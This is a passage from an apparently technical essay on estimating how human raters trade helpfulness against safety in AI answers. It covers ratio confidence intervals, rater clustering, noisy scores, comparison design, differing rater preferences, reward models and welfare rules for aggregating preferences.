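Dropping the refusals and fitting the rest would give a rate only for the people who were willing to trade, and a reader couldn't tell that from the rate itself. A two-part model uses one regression to predict who refuses and for which pairs, and another to estimate the exchange rate from the remaining choices. The company could then report, for example, that 20% refused to trade safety for helpfulness and that the others valued a point of safety at half a point of helpfulness. It would have to decide separately how to use such a result, and averaging the refusals in as zeros or as very large rates would be arbitrary.

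Joseph Raz and other philosophers have argued that some values can't be compared, even by someone willing to try. They consider what happens when one option improves slightly. Suppose a person thinks neither a career in law nor one in music is better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law should make law seem better. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the careers weren't equal. Critics reply that the person may just be unsure which is better, or that "better" is too vague for the question to have an answer.

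The same test works on AI answers. If raters split evenly between an answer that is one point more helpful and one that is two points safer, fixed weights predict that making the first answer another half a point more helpful will raise its share from 50% to 60%. If its share stays at 50%, and raters do notice half a point when the answers are otherwise alike, the values may be incomparable to them. Ordered logistic regression can represent this with cut-offs that are further apart for conflict pairs, so that more raters have no preference. But uncertain raters would produce the same pattern, so the data can't settle the philosophical dispute.

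### A map of all the rates

With more than two attributes, a company may want every pairwise rate in one table. Suppose the regression also gives brevity a weight of 0.2 per point. Dividing each weight by each of the others gives:

| One point of | Worth in helpfulness | Worth in safety | Worth in brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Brevity | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

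The entries always agree with each other because they are all calculated from the same three weights. A point of safety is worth half a point of helpfulness, and a point of helpfulness is worth four points of brevity, so a point of safety is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 points of brevity, as the table shows. Six attributes would give 15 pairwise rates, but any five rates that link all six attributes would determine the other ten.

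A real check requires separate estimates. The researcher collects one set of pairs that trade only safety against helpfulness, a second for helpfulness against brevity and a third for safety against brevity, and fits each set separately. If the first two sets give exchange rates of 0.5 and 4, the third should give about 2, their product. If it gives 3 instead, and sampling error (the subject of the next section) can't explain the gap, something differs between the sets. For example, the safety–brevity pairs may contain more medical requests, or their shorter answers may also leave out useful warnings.

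If the discrepancies are small, the researcher can combine the separate rates into one consistent table. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so least squares can find the weights that best fit all the estimates, with the more precise estimates counting more. Large discrepancies need an explanation first, because averaging them would hide the problem.

Rates are best expressed in units of an attribute whose weight is well above zero. If the brevity weight were 0.02 instead of 0.2, a point of safety would be worth 20 points of brevity, on a scale that has only four. A slightly different sample might give a brevity weight of 0.01, which would double the rate to 40, or a negative weight, which would give the rate the wrong sign. In all of these samples, a point of safety would still be worth about half a point of helpfulness.

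## How precisely exchange rates can be estimated

In the running example, a point of safety is worth half a point of helpfulness, because the fitted weights are 0.4 and 0.8. If the company collected another 1,000 ratings in the same way and fitted the model again, the rate might be 0.42 or 0.61. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies between such samples. A researcher can calculate it before collecting any ratings, using rough guesses about the weights and the pairs.

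### The standard error of a ratio

A comparison is most informative when nobody could predict the choice. In a logistic model its information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks A. That is 0.25 when raters split evenly, 0.18 for the ibuprofen pair and close to zero when everyone agrees. Let q be the average of p(1 − p) over all the pairs. Suppose also that the helpfulness differences and the safety differences each have a variance of 1, so that a typical gap is about one point, and that they have a correlation of c. After n comparisons:

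variance of each weight ≈ 1 / (n q (1 − c²))

covariance of the two weights ≈ −c / (n q (1 − c²))

If the safety weight comes out too high by a small amount s and the helpfulness weight too high by h, the rate r is off by about (s − r × h) divided by the helpfulness weight. The variance of s − r × h is the variance of s, plus r² times the variance of h, minus 2r times their covariance. Filling in the expressions above gives:

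variance of r ≈ (1 + r² + 2rc) / (n q (1 − c²) × helpfulness weight²)

Statisticians call this the delta method. *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models* (Daly, Hess and Ortúzar, 2023) shows that it gives the correct large-sample error for a ratio of choice-model weights, although textbooks usually present it as an approximation. A researcher can check this by writing an answer's value as helpfulness weight × (helpfulness + r × safety) and fitting the exchange rate r directly. This gives the same rate and the same standard error.

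With r = 0.5, n = 1,000, q = 0.2 and c = 0, the variance is 1.25 / (200 × 0.64), or 0.0098, and the standard error is its square root, 0.10. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of 0.5. After 1,000 ratings, the company could therefore be 95% confident that a point of safety is worth between 0.31 and 0.69 points of helpfulness.

The table shows how the error depends on the correlation. The second column gives the share of conflict pairs if the differences follow a normal distribution.

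| Correlation c | Conflict pairs | Standard error with 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 90% | 0.16 | 9,600 |
| −0.8 | 80% | 0.10 | 3,900 |
| −0.5 | 67% | 0.09 | 3,100 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 3,900 |
| +0.5 | 33% | 0.14 | 7,300 |
| +0.8 | 20% | 0.21 | 17,800 |

A set of mostly conflict pairs (c = −0.8) gives the same precision as a set with no correlation. A set in which one answer is usually better on both attributes (c = +0.8) doubles the error, so it needs more than four times as many ratings to reach the same precision. The individual weights have standard errors of 0.12 in both sets, but their errors combine differently in the ratio. When the two attributes rise together, a safety weight that is too high tends to come with a helpfulness weight that is too low, and both errors push the ratio up. In conflict pairs, the two weights tend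 to be too high together or too low together, so their errors largely cancel in the ratio.

The error is smallest when c equals −r, here −0.5. As c falls below that, the pairs become too alike. At −0.95, nearly all of them trade about one point of helpfulness for one point of safety, so the data can't show how raters would respond to a different trade-off.

Holding q at 0.2 throughout is a simplification, because conflict pairs are closer calls and so have a slightly higher q. If the differences were normally distributed, q would be 0.23, 0.21 and 0.20 at correlations of −0.8, 0 and +0.8, and the standard errors would be 0.091, 0.096 and 0.212.

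Larger gaps between paired answers reduce the error more than extra ratings do. If every gap doubled, q would fall to about 0.16 because more choices would be predictable, but the error would still drop from 0.096 to 0.055. Getting the same drop without widening the gaps would take three times as many ratings. As with any constructed pairs, the gaps should stay within the range found between real answers.

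Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. If two groups of raters each make 1,000 comparisons, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 0.14, so rates of 0.5 and 0.7 would be statistically indistinguishable.

### When the denominator is close to zero

The delta method gives a symmetric interval, but the uncertainty in a ratio is asymmetric. If the true helpfulness weight is slightly below the estimate, the exchange rate rises by more than it would fall if the weight were above the estimate by the same amount. This asymmetry matters with 100 comparisons but hardly matters with 1,000.

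Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, avoids the division. The researcher picks a candidate rate, say 0.8, and calculates the safety weight minus 0.8 times the helpfulness weight. If the candidate is right, the result should differ from zero only by sampling error. Here the result is 0.4 − 0.64 = −0.24, with a standard error of 0.09. That is more than two standard errors from zero, so the researcher rejects 0.8. For a candidate of 0.6 the result is −0.08, which is within one standard error of zero, so the researcher keeps 0.6. The 95% interval contains every candidate that isn't rejected.

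| Comparisons | Delta interval | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.11 to 1.11 | −0.05 to 1.48 |

The two methods give very different results when the denominator could be zero, as with the brevity weight of 0.02 that made a point of safety worth 20 points of brevity. If that weight has a standard error of 0.07, like the other two, the delta interval is 20 plus or minus 139. Fieller's method instead rules out only the rates between −3.2 and 2.3. This result is strange, but it describes the data accurately. Raters may care slightly about brevity, in which case a point of safety is worth at least 2.3 points of it and perhaps hundreds, or they may prefer longer answers, which makes the rate negative.

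Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that such unbounded results appear exactly when the denominator is not significantly different from zero, and that no method can avoid them. A method that always gives a finite interval can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated 5%. Reporting a rate only when its interval is finite does not solve the problem, because, as Franz notes, the reported intervals can also have very low coverage.

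Often the simplest remedy is to invert the ratio so that the safety weight is the denominator. With the same data, a point of brevity is then worth an estimated 0.05 points of safety, with a finite Fieller interval from −0.31 to 0.43.

Simulation is another common approach. The researcher draws thousands of pairs of weights from a normal distribution with the estimated means, variances and covariance, divides one weight by the other in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the ratios. The resulting interval captures the lopsidedness. However, Gatta, Marcucci and Scaccia (2014), in *Willingness to pay confidence interval estimation methods*, warn against using the standard deviation of the simulated ratios, because a ratio of two normal variables has no variance, so the figure doesn't converge as more pairs are drawn. Simulated intervals are also always finite, so they fail in the brevity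 example too. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the actual ratings, doesn't solve the problem either. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports that its percentile intervals have the same large-sample properties as delta intervals as the denominator approaches zero.

The choice of interval method matters little when the denominator is estimated precisely. *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay* (Hole, 2007) tested delta, Fieller, simulated and bootstrap intervals on artificial data and found them similar and reasonably accurate in most scenarios. The delta method was the most accurate with well-behaved data, and the bootstrap handled noise and a misspecified model better. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) also recommends the delta method, with a correction for bias, even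 though Fieller's intervals were more accurate in some of its simulations with 50 or fewer observations.

Gatta and colleagues cite a rule that the delta method can be trusted when the denominator is at least 8.75 times its standard error. In the running example, the helpfulness weight is 11.3 times its standard error after 1,000 comparisons, and it would reach 8.75 times after about 600. When the ratio is lower, researchers can use Fieller's method, which takes only a few more lines of code. Lye, an economist at the University of Melbourne, gives worked examples in Stata and R. For curved value functions, such as those with diminishing returns, Gatta and colleagues describe refitting the model with the rate fixed at each candidate value and keeping the candidates that don't fit significantly worse.

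### Many judgements from few raters

The standard error above treats the 1,000 comparisons as independent. In practice, 20 people may have made 50 each. A rater who cares unusually strongly about safety leans towards the safer answer in all 50, so her fiftieth choice adds less information than a new person's first. Molitor and colleagues note that ignoring this dependence between a rater's choices generally understates the uncertainty in conjoint experiments.

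The usual correction is to cluster the standard errors by rater. For each judgement, the researcher subtracts the predicted probability from the choice (1 or 0) and multiplies the result by the attribute differences. Ordinary robust standard errors use the square of each product separately, while clustered ones sum each rater's products before squaring, so a rater's consistent leanings add up and random slips cancel out. Most statistical software can do this if the data include a column identifying the rater.

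Suppose raters agree on the helpfulness weight, but their safety weights vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. This variation adds roughly 0.4² divided by the number of raters to the variance of the estimated safety weight, however many comparisons each rater makes.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Standard error if independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
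| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 20 people barely reduces the standard error, which cannot fall below 0.11 without more raters. An analyst who forgot to cluster by rater would report 0.03. If each rater makes 20 comparisons, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 295 raters and 5,900 comparisons, instead of the 3,900 comparisons that the simple formula gives. A 95% interval should also use a larger multiplier when there are few raters. For 20 raters, it is 2.09 instead of 1.96.

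Judgments can cluster by pair as well as by person. If 50 people judge the same 20 pairs, and the safer answer happens to have a warmer tone in several of them, all 50 may favour the safer answer for its tone. A sample with few distinct pairs is as fragile as one with few raters, and the researcher can cluster by pair in the same way.

The earlier warning about checking results as they arrive also applies to exchange rates. Molitor and colleagues simulated an experiment in which attributes had no effect and tested one effect after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The conventional test gave a false positive at some point in about 35% of runs, instead of the nominal 5%. They offer several stopping rules with their own intervals, and the rule of stopping when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it excludes zero, suits exchange rates well. Their method covers sums and differences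 of linear regression coefficients, not ratios. Fieller's rearrangement allows it to be used for a ratio, because the safety coefficient minus a candidate rate times the helpfulness coefficient is such a difference. The resulting interval would be for the ratio of average effects, not for the exchange rate itself.

### Noisy attribute scores

So far we have considered only the uncertainty in people's choices. The methods for calculating intervals come largely from transport and health economics, where the researcher sets the attributes and so knows their exact values, such as a fare of £5. With AI systems, an attribute such as a safety score of 3 is someone's judgement, which adds a second source of uncertainty.

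Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences instead of noise. Suppose the differences in helpfulness scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the differences in safety scores 0.6, and that the two attributes and their errors are uncorrelated. Noise weakens the link between a score and the choice, so each fitted weight shrinks in proportion to its reliability:

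helpfulness: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

safety: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The estimated rate is 0.24 / 0.72, or 0.33, instead of 0.5. The noise also lowers the scale a little, but that cancels out in the ratio. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this error. With 3,900 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.42, which excludes the true rate of 0.5. The company would conclude with some confidence that its raters care less about safety than they actually do.

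Correlation between the attributes increases the error caused by noisy scores. With the same amount of noise, the estimate falls to 0.25 if the true differences correlate at +0.8 and to 0.19 if they correlate at −0.8. In conflict pairs, a gain in helpfulness also indicates a loss of safety, so the estimated effect of the better-measured attribute includes part of the other's effect. Choosing mostly conflict pairs therefore makes the estimate more sensitive to noisy scores, though it doesn't reduce precision. A correlation of −0.5, which was best for precision, gives an estimate of 0.30, not much worse than with no correlation.

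The reliability that matters here is that of the score differences, which is usually lower than that of the scores themselves. Two answers to the same request tend to be similar, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the real variation but none of the noise. If safety scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the scores of the two answers in a pair correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

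When the attributes are uncorrelated, the researcher can correct for measurement error by dividing each attribute's fitted weight by that attribute's reliability. But reliability must itself be estimated, which adds uncertainty. If safety's true reliability were anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.60, a range as wide as the interval from sampling error with 3,900 comparisons. When the attributes are correlated, the correction requires the full covariance matrix.

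Improving the scores is better than correcting the estimate afterwards. Averaging the scores of k independent raters raises a reliability of R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Three raters raise the reliability of the safety scores from 0.6 to 0.82, and six raise it to 0.9. With six, safety is measured as reliably as helpfulness, so if the two attributes are uncorrelated, their weights shrink equally and the estimated rate returns to 0.5. Spending money on a second and third safety score may therefore help more than spending it on more comparisons. In the HelpSteer2 collection, raters agreed far less about coherence (0.43) than about correctness (0.79). If those figures were the reliabilities of the differences, the weight of coherence relative to correctness, estimated from single scores, would be about half its true value.

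Constructed pairs offer another way to reduce the bias. If a researcher made 200 pairs by adding the same pharmacist sentence to different answers, the average change in safety score over all 200 is much less noisy than the change in any one pair. Using that average for each of those pairs removes most of the bias, provided there are several kinds of edit that trade the attributes at different ratios.

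### Choosing the most informative comparisons

A researcher with thousands of candidate pairs and money for a few hundred judgements can pick the pairs that will reduce the error most. The standard approach is D-optimal design, which minimises the joint uncertainty about all the weights. For two attributes with fixed spreads, it favours a set of pairs in which the differences on the two attributes are uncorrelated. This is nearly ideal for estimating the exchange rate, but in the running example it takes 25% more comparisons than a correlation of −0.5 for the same precision.

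Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, choose all the comparisons before collecting any judgements. They prove that an optimal design for d weights needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons (three for two weights, 21 for six), each repeated as often as the budget allows. In simulations, their method matched the lowest error of the best competing method with 60 rounds of feedback instead of 100 on synthetic data, 150 instead of 500 on the Nectar dataset, and 300 instead of 1,000 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, make the calculation feasible for trillions of possible comparisons and report a tenfold saving on Nectar.

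These savings are probably an upper limit for exchange rates. Both papers measured how many answers the model ranked in the wrong order, not how far its weights were from the true ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also simulated all the feedback. Their models had 36 or 100 weights on embedding features, and with so many weights, random sampling easily leaves some poorly covered. With two or three named attributes, a table of planned gaps provides most of the same benefit. Repeating only three comparisons would also be unwise, because it couldn't reveal diminishing returns or a threshold.

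Adaptive designs use early choices to make a first estimate of the rate, then use that estimate to pick later comparisons. This helps because the most informative pairs depend on the rate. In the running example, they are the break-even pairs, which trade one point of helpfulness for two of safety. If the helpfulness weight were already known precisely from a small, varied sample, 400 break-even pairs would give the same precision as 1,000 uncorrelated pairs with the same total spread of differences.

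*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) tests an algorithm that chooses both the rater and the pair to be compared. After each label, it refits the model and looks for the combination that would add the most information. In a simulation with five weights, 20 raters and 1,000 labels, the average error in the weights was 1.25, compared with 3.30 for random choice and 1.48 when the algorithm chose only the pairs. That is a large improvement, but the error was still greater than the length of the vector of true weights, which was 1.12. The options in the simulation differed very little, and no selection rule could make up for that. Choosing 50 labels at a time raised the error only to 1.29 and cut the computing time from 1,001 seconds to 28, which matters more to anyone who has to send work out in batches.

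The gains on real judgements were small. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons from PRISM and used them to pick the best answer to each question. People had given the picked answers an average score of 69.7 with batches of 50, compared with 68.7 when the training comparisons were random. The gap was half as large with batches of 100.

It is also unclear how much adapting helps when each comparison is between two answers. Mukherjee and colleagues tried an adaptive version and saw no benefit for such comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that a fixed design of that type had an error of 1.84, against 1.48 for their own method of choosing pairs. The Liu result is more relevant to exchange rates because it is about weights, while the Mukherjee result is about ranking.

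Letting an algorithm choose raters is riskier than letting it choose pairs. Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent rater is not always the most informative. On the ibuprofen pair, someone four times as consistent as the average rater would pick answer A 99% of the time, so her choice would reveal less about the weights than an average rater's. But Liu and colleagues assume that everyone has the same exchange rates and differs only in consistency. If rates differ, an algorithm that keeps choosing the same raters is measuring those people's rates. A company that wants a figure for its users should fix the mix of raters in advance and let the algorithm choose only the pairs.

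### Theoretical bounds

Several papers prove how many comparisons are enough to learn weights to a given accuracy. Cherukuri and Lala give the number for several objectives as being of the order of

d × log(1/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of objectives, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of missing it. Besides requiring differences that span every objective, the result assumes that a single set of weights governs each comparison, that choices follow the logistic model, that the differences have a maximum size and that somebody has measured the objectives without error. Earlier sections and this one give reasons to doubt each of the first two and the last.

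Even where the assumptions hold, the expression doesn't give a sample size, because "of the order of" leaves out an unknown constant. For two attributes, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, it comes to 2,400 times that constant. If the constant were 1, the bound would be close to the 3,900 comparisons calculated above, but it could as easily be 50. The error is also in different units, since it is the angle between the true and estimated weights. An angle of 0.05 radians (about three degrees) changes a rate of 0.5 by about 0.06.

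The proof also has a gap. In the appendix, Cherukuri and Lala require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε'², then set ε' proportional to ε². Together, these steps give 1/ε⁴, not the stated 1/ε², so halving the error would take sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. For an ordinary logistic regression, the standard error formula supports the factor of four, so the stated result is probably right in this simple case, even though the proof doesn't establish it.

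Mukherjee et al. and Liu et al. also leave the constants in their bounds for choice data unspecified. Bounds like these are useful for comparing methods and for seeing how the amount of data needed grows with the number of attributes, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

A researcher can estimate the precision of exchange rates in an afternoon by running a simulation. The researcher takes the attribute differences from a few hundred pilot pairs, guesses the weights, and generates artificial choices for the planned number of raters, including realistic variation between raters and noise in the scores. Fitting the model to 1,000 such datasets shows how widely the estimated rates scatter and how far their average lies from the rate used to generate the data. If the average is 0.33 when the true rate is 0.5, the budget should go to better scores before more comparisons.

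## When people hold different exchange rates

The regression in the running example pooled everybody's choices and gave weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. Suppose the raters are two groups of equal size. Both give helpfulness a weight of 0.8, but one gives safety no weight and the other gives it 0.8, so their exchange rates are 0 and 1. If the attribute differences are uncorrelated and typically about one point, a pooled regression returns a rate of about 0.48, which neither group holds.

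On break-even pairs, which trade one point of helpfulness for two of safety, 69% of the first group and 31% of the second pick the more helpful answer. Raters therefore split evenly overall, so checking for an even split does not reveal the difference between the groups. On the ibuprofen pair, the two groups together choose answer A 76% of the time, almost exactly what the pooled weights predict.

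The groups become visible only when each person makes several choices. Suppose everyone judges ten break-even pairs. If every rater had an even chance of choosing either side, about 11% of them would favour the same side at least eight times out of ten. In the divided population, about 36% would. To detect such differences, researchers therefore have to record who made each choice and give each rater more than a few pairs.

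People who choose more consistently also have more influence on the pooled rate. If the half who care about safety chose twice as consistently, with both weights at 1.6, their exchange rate would still be 1, but the pooled rate would rise to about 0.56.

### What a pooled reward model learns

A reward model trained on everybody's choices has the same problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. It proves that when there is hidden context, a model trained in the usual way ranks responses by their Borda count, a term from voting that here means the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others.

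The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random and a model that can give any response any score. Training then adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate matches its actual win rate, except for the effect of a small penalty on large scores. A response that wins more often therefore gets a higher score, whatever the reasons for its wins.

This makes the reward model's trade-off depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters ignore safety, 40% weigh it equally with helpfulness, and nobody makes mistakes.

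| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Win rate without the vague answer | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Careful | 3 | 3 | 40% | 70% |
| Vague | 2 | 3 | – | 20% |

Everybody prefers the careful answer to the vague one, so the vague answer provides no information about how people trade helpfulness for safety. Yet adding the vague answer moves the careful answer from second place to first, and the reward model switches from ranking one point of helpfulness above three points of safety to ranking it below them.

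Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely said they preferred the vague answer to the careful one, the careful answer's win rate would drop to 40% and the full answer would come first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is well known for rewarding this kind of misreporting.

Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, while a minority needs the information badly. The chatbot learns to leave it out, although including it would do more good on average. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could let a few people with extreme views dominate.

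Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling people's comparisons orders responses by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Different exchange rates violate that condition. For example, someone who cares unusually strongly about safety agrees with the average rater about an answer that scores 0 for safety, but values an answer that scores 4 much more than the average rater does. When the comparisons are anonymous, no method can always recover average utility, even from unlimited data.

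For data without rater identities, they suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. They tried this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness judgements, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness judgements, and 53% when it was trained on both. A low figure is a sign that something hidden is affecting the raters' choices, but it doesn't show what that is.

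### Estimating a spread of rates

With rater identities and repeated choices, a researcher can estimate how the weights vary between people. The simplest extension of the logistic model gives each person their own weights, drawn from a distribution across the population. Economists call this a random-coefficient or mixed logit model. If only the safety weight varies, fitting it works like this:

1. Assume a shape for the distribution, such as a normal curve, and guess its mean and standard deviation.
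2. Draw several hundred safety weights from it.
3. For each draw, calculate the probability of every choice a person made and multiply these together. Then average the products over the draws.
4. Multiply the results for all the people, and adjust the mean and standard deviation until the total is as large as possible.

The order in step 3 matters because averaging the probability of each choice separately would discard the fact that the same person made all of them.

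In the divided population, a normal curve would have a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. This curve describes the amount of disagreement well, but it puts most people near the middle, where there is nobody, and implies that 16% prefer less safe answers. A curve restricted to positive weights avoids implying that anyone prefers less safe answers, but it cannot include people whose weight is exactly zero. If the helpfulness weight varies too, some draws will fall near zero, and dividing by them will produce enormous exchange rates. It is therefore safer to write the model in terms of the exchange rate and give that a distribution.

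Estimates for individuals need a further step, because a few dozen choices give a very noisy weight. A hierarchical model pulls each person's estimate towards the population mean:

adjusted weight = mean + k × (own estimate − mean)

k = variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance)

The variance between people is 0.4², or 0.16. If each person makes 20 comparisons, the formula from the previous section gives a sampling variance of about 0.25, so k is 0.39. Someone whose own choices suggest a safety weight of 1.2 gets an adjusted weight of 0.71. With 100 comparisons, k rises to 0.76 and the adjusted weight to 1.01.

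Shrinking the estimates reduces the average error but also understates how much people differ. After 20 comparisons, people who ignore safety would get an adjusted weight of 0.24 on average, and those who weigh it equally would get 0.56. The adjusted weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with a true value of 0.4. Researchers reporting how much people differ should therefore use the spread of the fitted distribution, not the spread of the adjusted weights.

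A third model divides people into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weights. The usual algorithm starts with a guess at each group's weights, assigns each person to the group whose weights best explain their choices, refits the weights, and repeats the last two steps until the results barely change. In the running example, someone who picks the safer answer in eight of ten break-even pairs has a 99% probability of belonging to the equal-weight group, but someone who picks it in six of ten has an 83% probability. A better version therefore splits uncertain people between groups in proportion to these probabilities.

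A model that sorts people into groups suits a population with distinct camps, while a model with random weights suits one whose exchange rates vary smoothly. To choose between them, the researcher can hold back a few of each person's choices, fit both models to the rest, and see which predicts the held-back choices better. The same test helps set the number of groups, because adding groups always improves the fit to the choices used to estimate the model.

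### Learning the "value systems" of a society

Some algorithms use the group approach to learn both what each value means and how people weigh it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines a society's value system as one shared measure of each value plus a set of weights for each group. Its algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and refitting the model, with an added reward for making the groups' predicted choices differ.

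They tested it on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains, which the researchers turned into three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. One set of weights for everybody matched 80.7% of choices. Using separate weights for two groups matched 81.5%, and for three groups 84.5%.

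| Group | Travellers (average of ten runs) | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups make sense given people's reasons for travelling, which the algorithm had not seen. In the time group, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% overall. In the cost group, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall.

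Still, the gain from grouping is small, and some of it would appear even if everyone had the same weights, because each traveller is placed in the group that best fits their nine choices. Other results from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the definitions of the values mattered more than the differences between people. When they relaxed the requirement that the learned measures match those definitions, a single set of weights matched 89.5% of choices, more than three groups did under the original requirement. A neural network with no values built in, fitted to all the travellers as one person, matched 96.4%. The network may have partly memorised the 3,492 choices, but much of what looked like disagreement may still have come from a poor model of comfort.

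The researchers also chose the number of groups. The algorithm always used as many groups as they allowed, and their own score for balancing fit against distinctness was best with two. The weights are not exchange rates in minutes or francs, because a network sets the units of each value.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) follows up on this work, moving from single choices to sequences of actions and from people to simulated agents. In one domain, firefighters balance professional conduct against saving lives by any means. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against pedestrians' safety and a comfortable ride. The new algorithm collects further comparisons from the agents as it learns.

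| Domain | Sets of weights built in | Groups found | New algorithm | Earlier multi-objective method | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 5 | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Car | 14 | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 89.0% | 77.1% |

The last three columns give the share of held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly. These results show that the new algorithm can find groups when its assumptions hold. The researchers gave the agents fixed linear weights and a common understanding of each value, as the algorithm assumes. Each agent also supplied 300 or 400 judgements before the extra questions began, far more than most raters would give. Even so, the algorithm merged the car's 14 sets of weights into about five groups. Simulations can't settle whether people who judge AI answers fall into groups at all.

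### Disagreement about harm

People may also disagree about the scores that the weights multiply. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline cases. Ratings varied most for requests of middling to fairly high harm. People were divided, for instance, over a question about which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

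The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Raters who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. The traits' share is small partly because the requests varied so much, but it is still a reason not to substitute demographic groups for each person's own judgements.

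Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the ratings. GPT-4.1 was off by 25 points on average after seeing the group's mean ratings for 100 requests, and by 20 after seeing the individual's own ratings for the same requests. Even an error of 20 points would make many borderline cases hard to classify.

These ratings matter for estimating exchange rates because a difference in perceived harm can look like a difference in the weight given to safety. Suppose a researcher uses the average safety scores for everyone, and one rater sees only half the average gap in safety between answers. Her fitted safety weight will be half its true value, so she will seem to care less about safety when she actually sees a smaller difference between the answers. Using each rater's own scores separates the two explanations, although single scores are noisier than averages. The distinction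 matters in practice because better information about ibuprofen might change her safety score but not the weight she gives safety.

### Deciding whose rate to use

Knowing everyone's exchange rate doesn't settle which one an assistant should follow. A company may be able to avoid the question by giving people or groups their own versions of the assistant, as in the personalised fine-tuning of PRISM-X. If everybody gets the same assistant, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their preferences.

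Averaging the exchange rates themselves is a poor rule because the result depends on which way the rates are expressed. Suppose half of the users would give up a quarter of a point of helpfulness for a point of safety, and the other half would give up four points. The average is 2.125 points of helpfulness per point of safety, so safety seems worth about twice as much as helpfulness. Expressing the same rates as points of safety per point of helpfulness also gives an average of 2.125, which implies the opposite.

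It makes more sense to compare how well each possible assistant serves each group. Suppose the company has put both groups' satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and the groups are the same size:

| Assistant | People who ignore safety | People who weigh both equally | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 2 | **6** | 4.5 | 2 |
| Balanced | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | **5.3** | 4 |
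| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

The utilitarian rule picks the highest average. Nash welfare uses the geometric mean, which favours results that are both high and equal. The egalitarian rule looks only at the worst-off group. All three belong to one family, the power means:

welfare = (share₁ × u₁^p + share₂ × u₂^p)^(1/p)

The shares are the groups' sizes, and u₁ and u₂ are their satisfaction. Setting p to 1 gives the average, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting it fall towards minus infinity gives the worst-off rule. Lower values of p protect whoever does badly more. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family to judge voting rules, because people disagree about what counts as fair.

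Group sizes affect these rules differently. If 70% of people weighed both values equally, the cautious assistant would have the highest average, at 5.0 against 4.9 and 4.4 for the others. The worst-off rule does not take size into account, so a group of 1% can determine the result.

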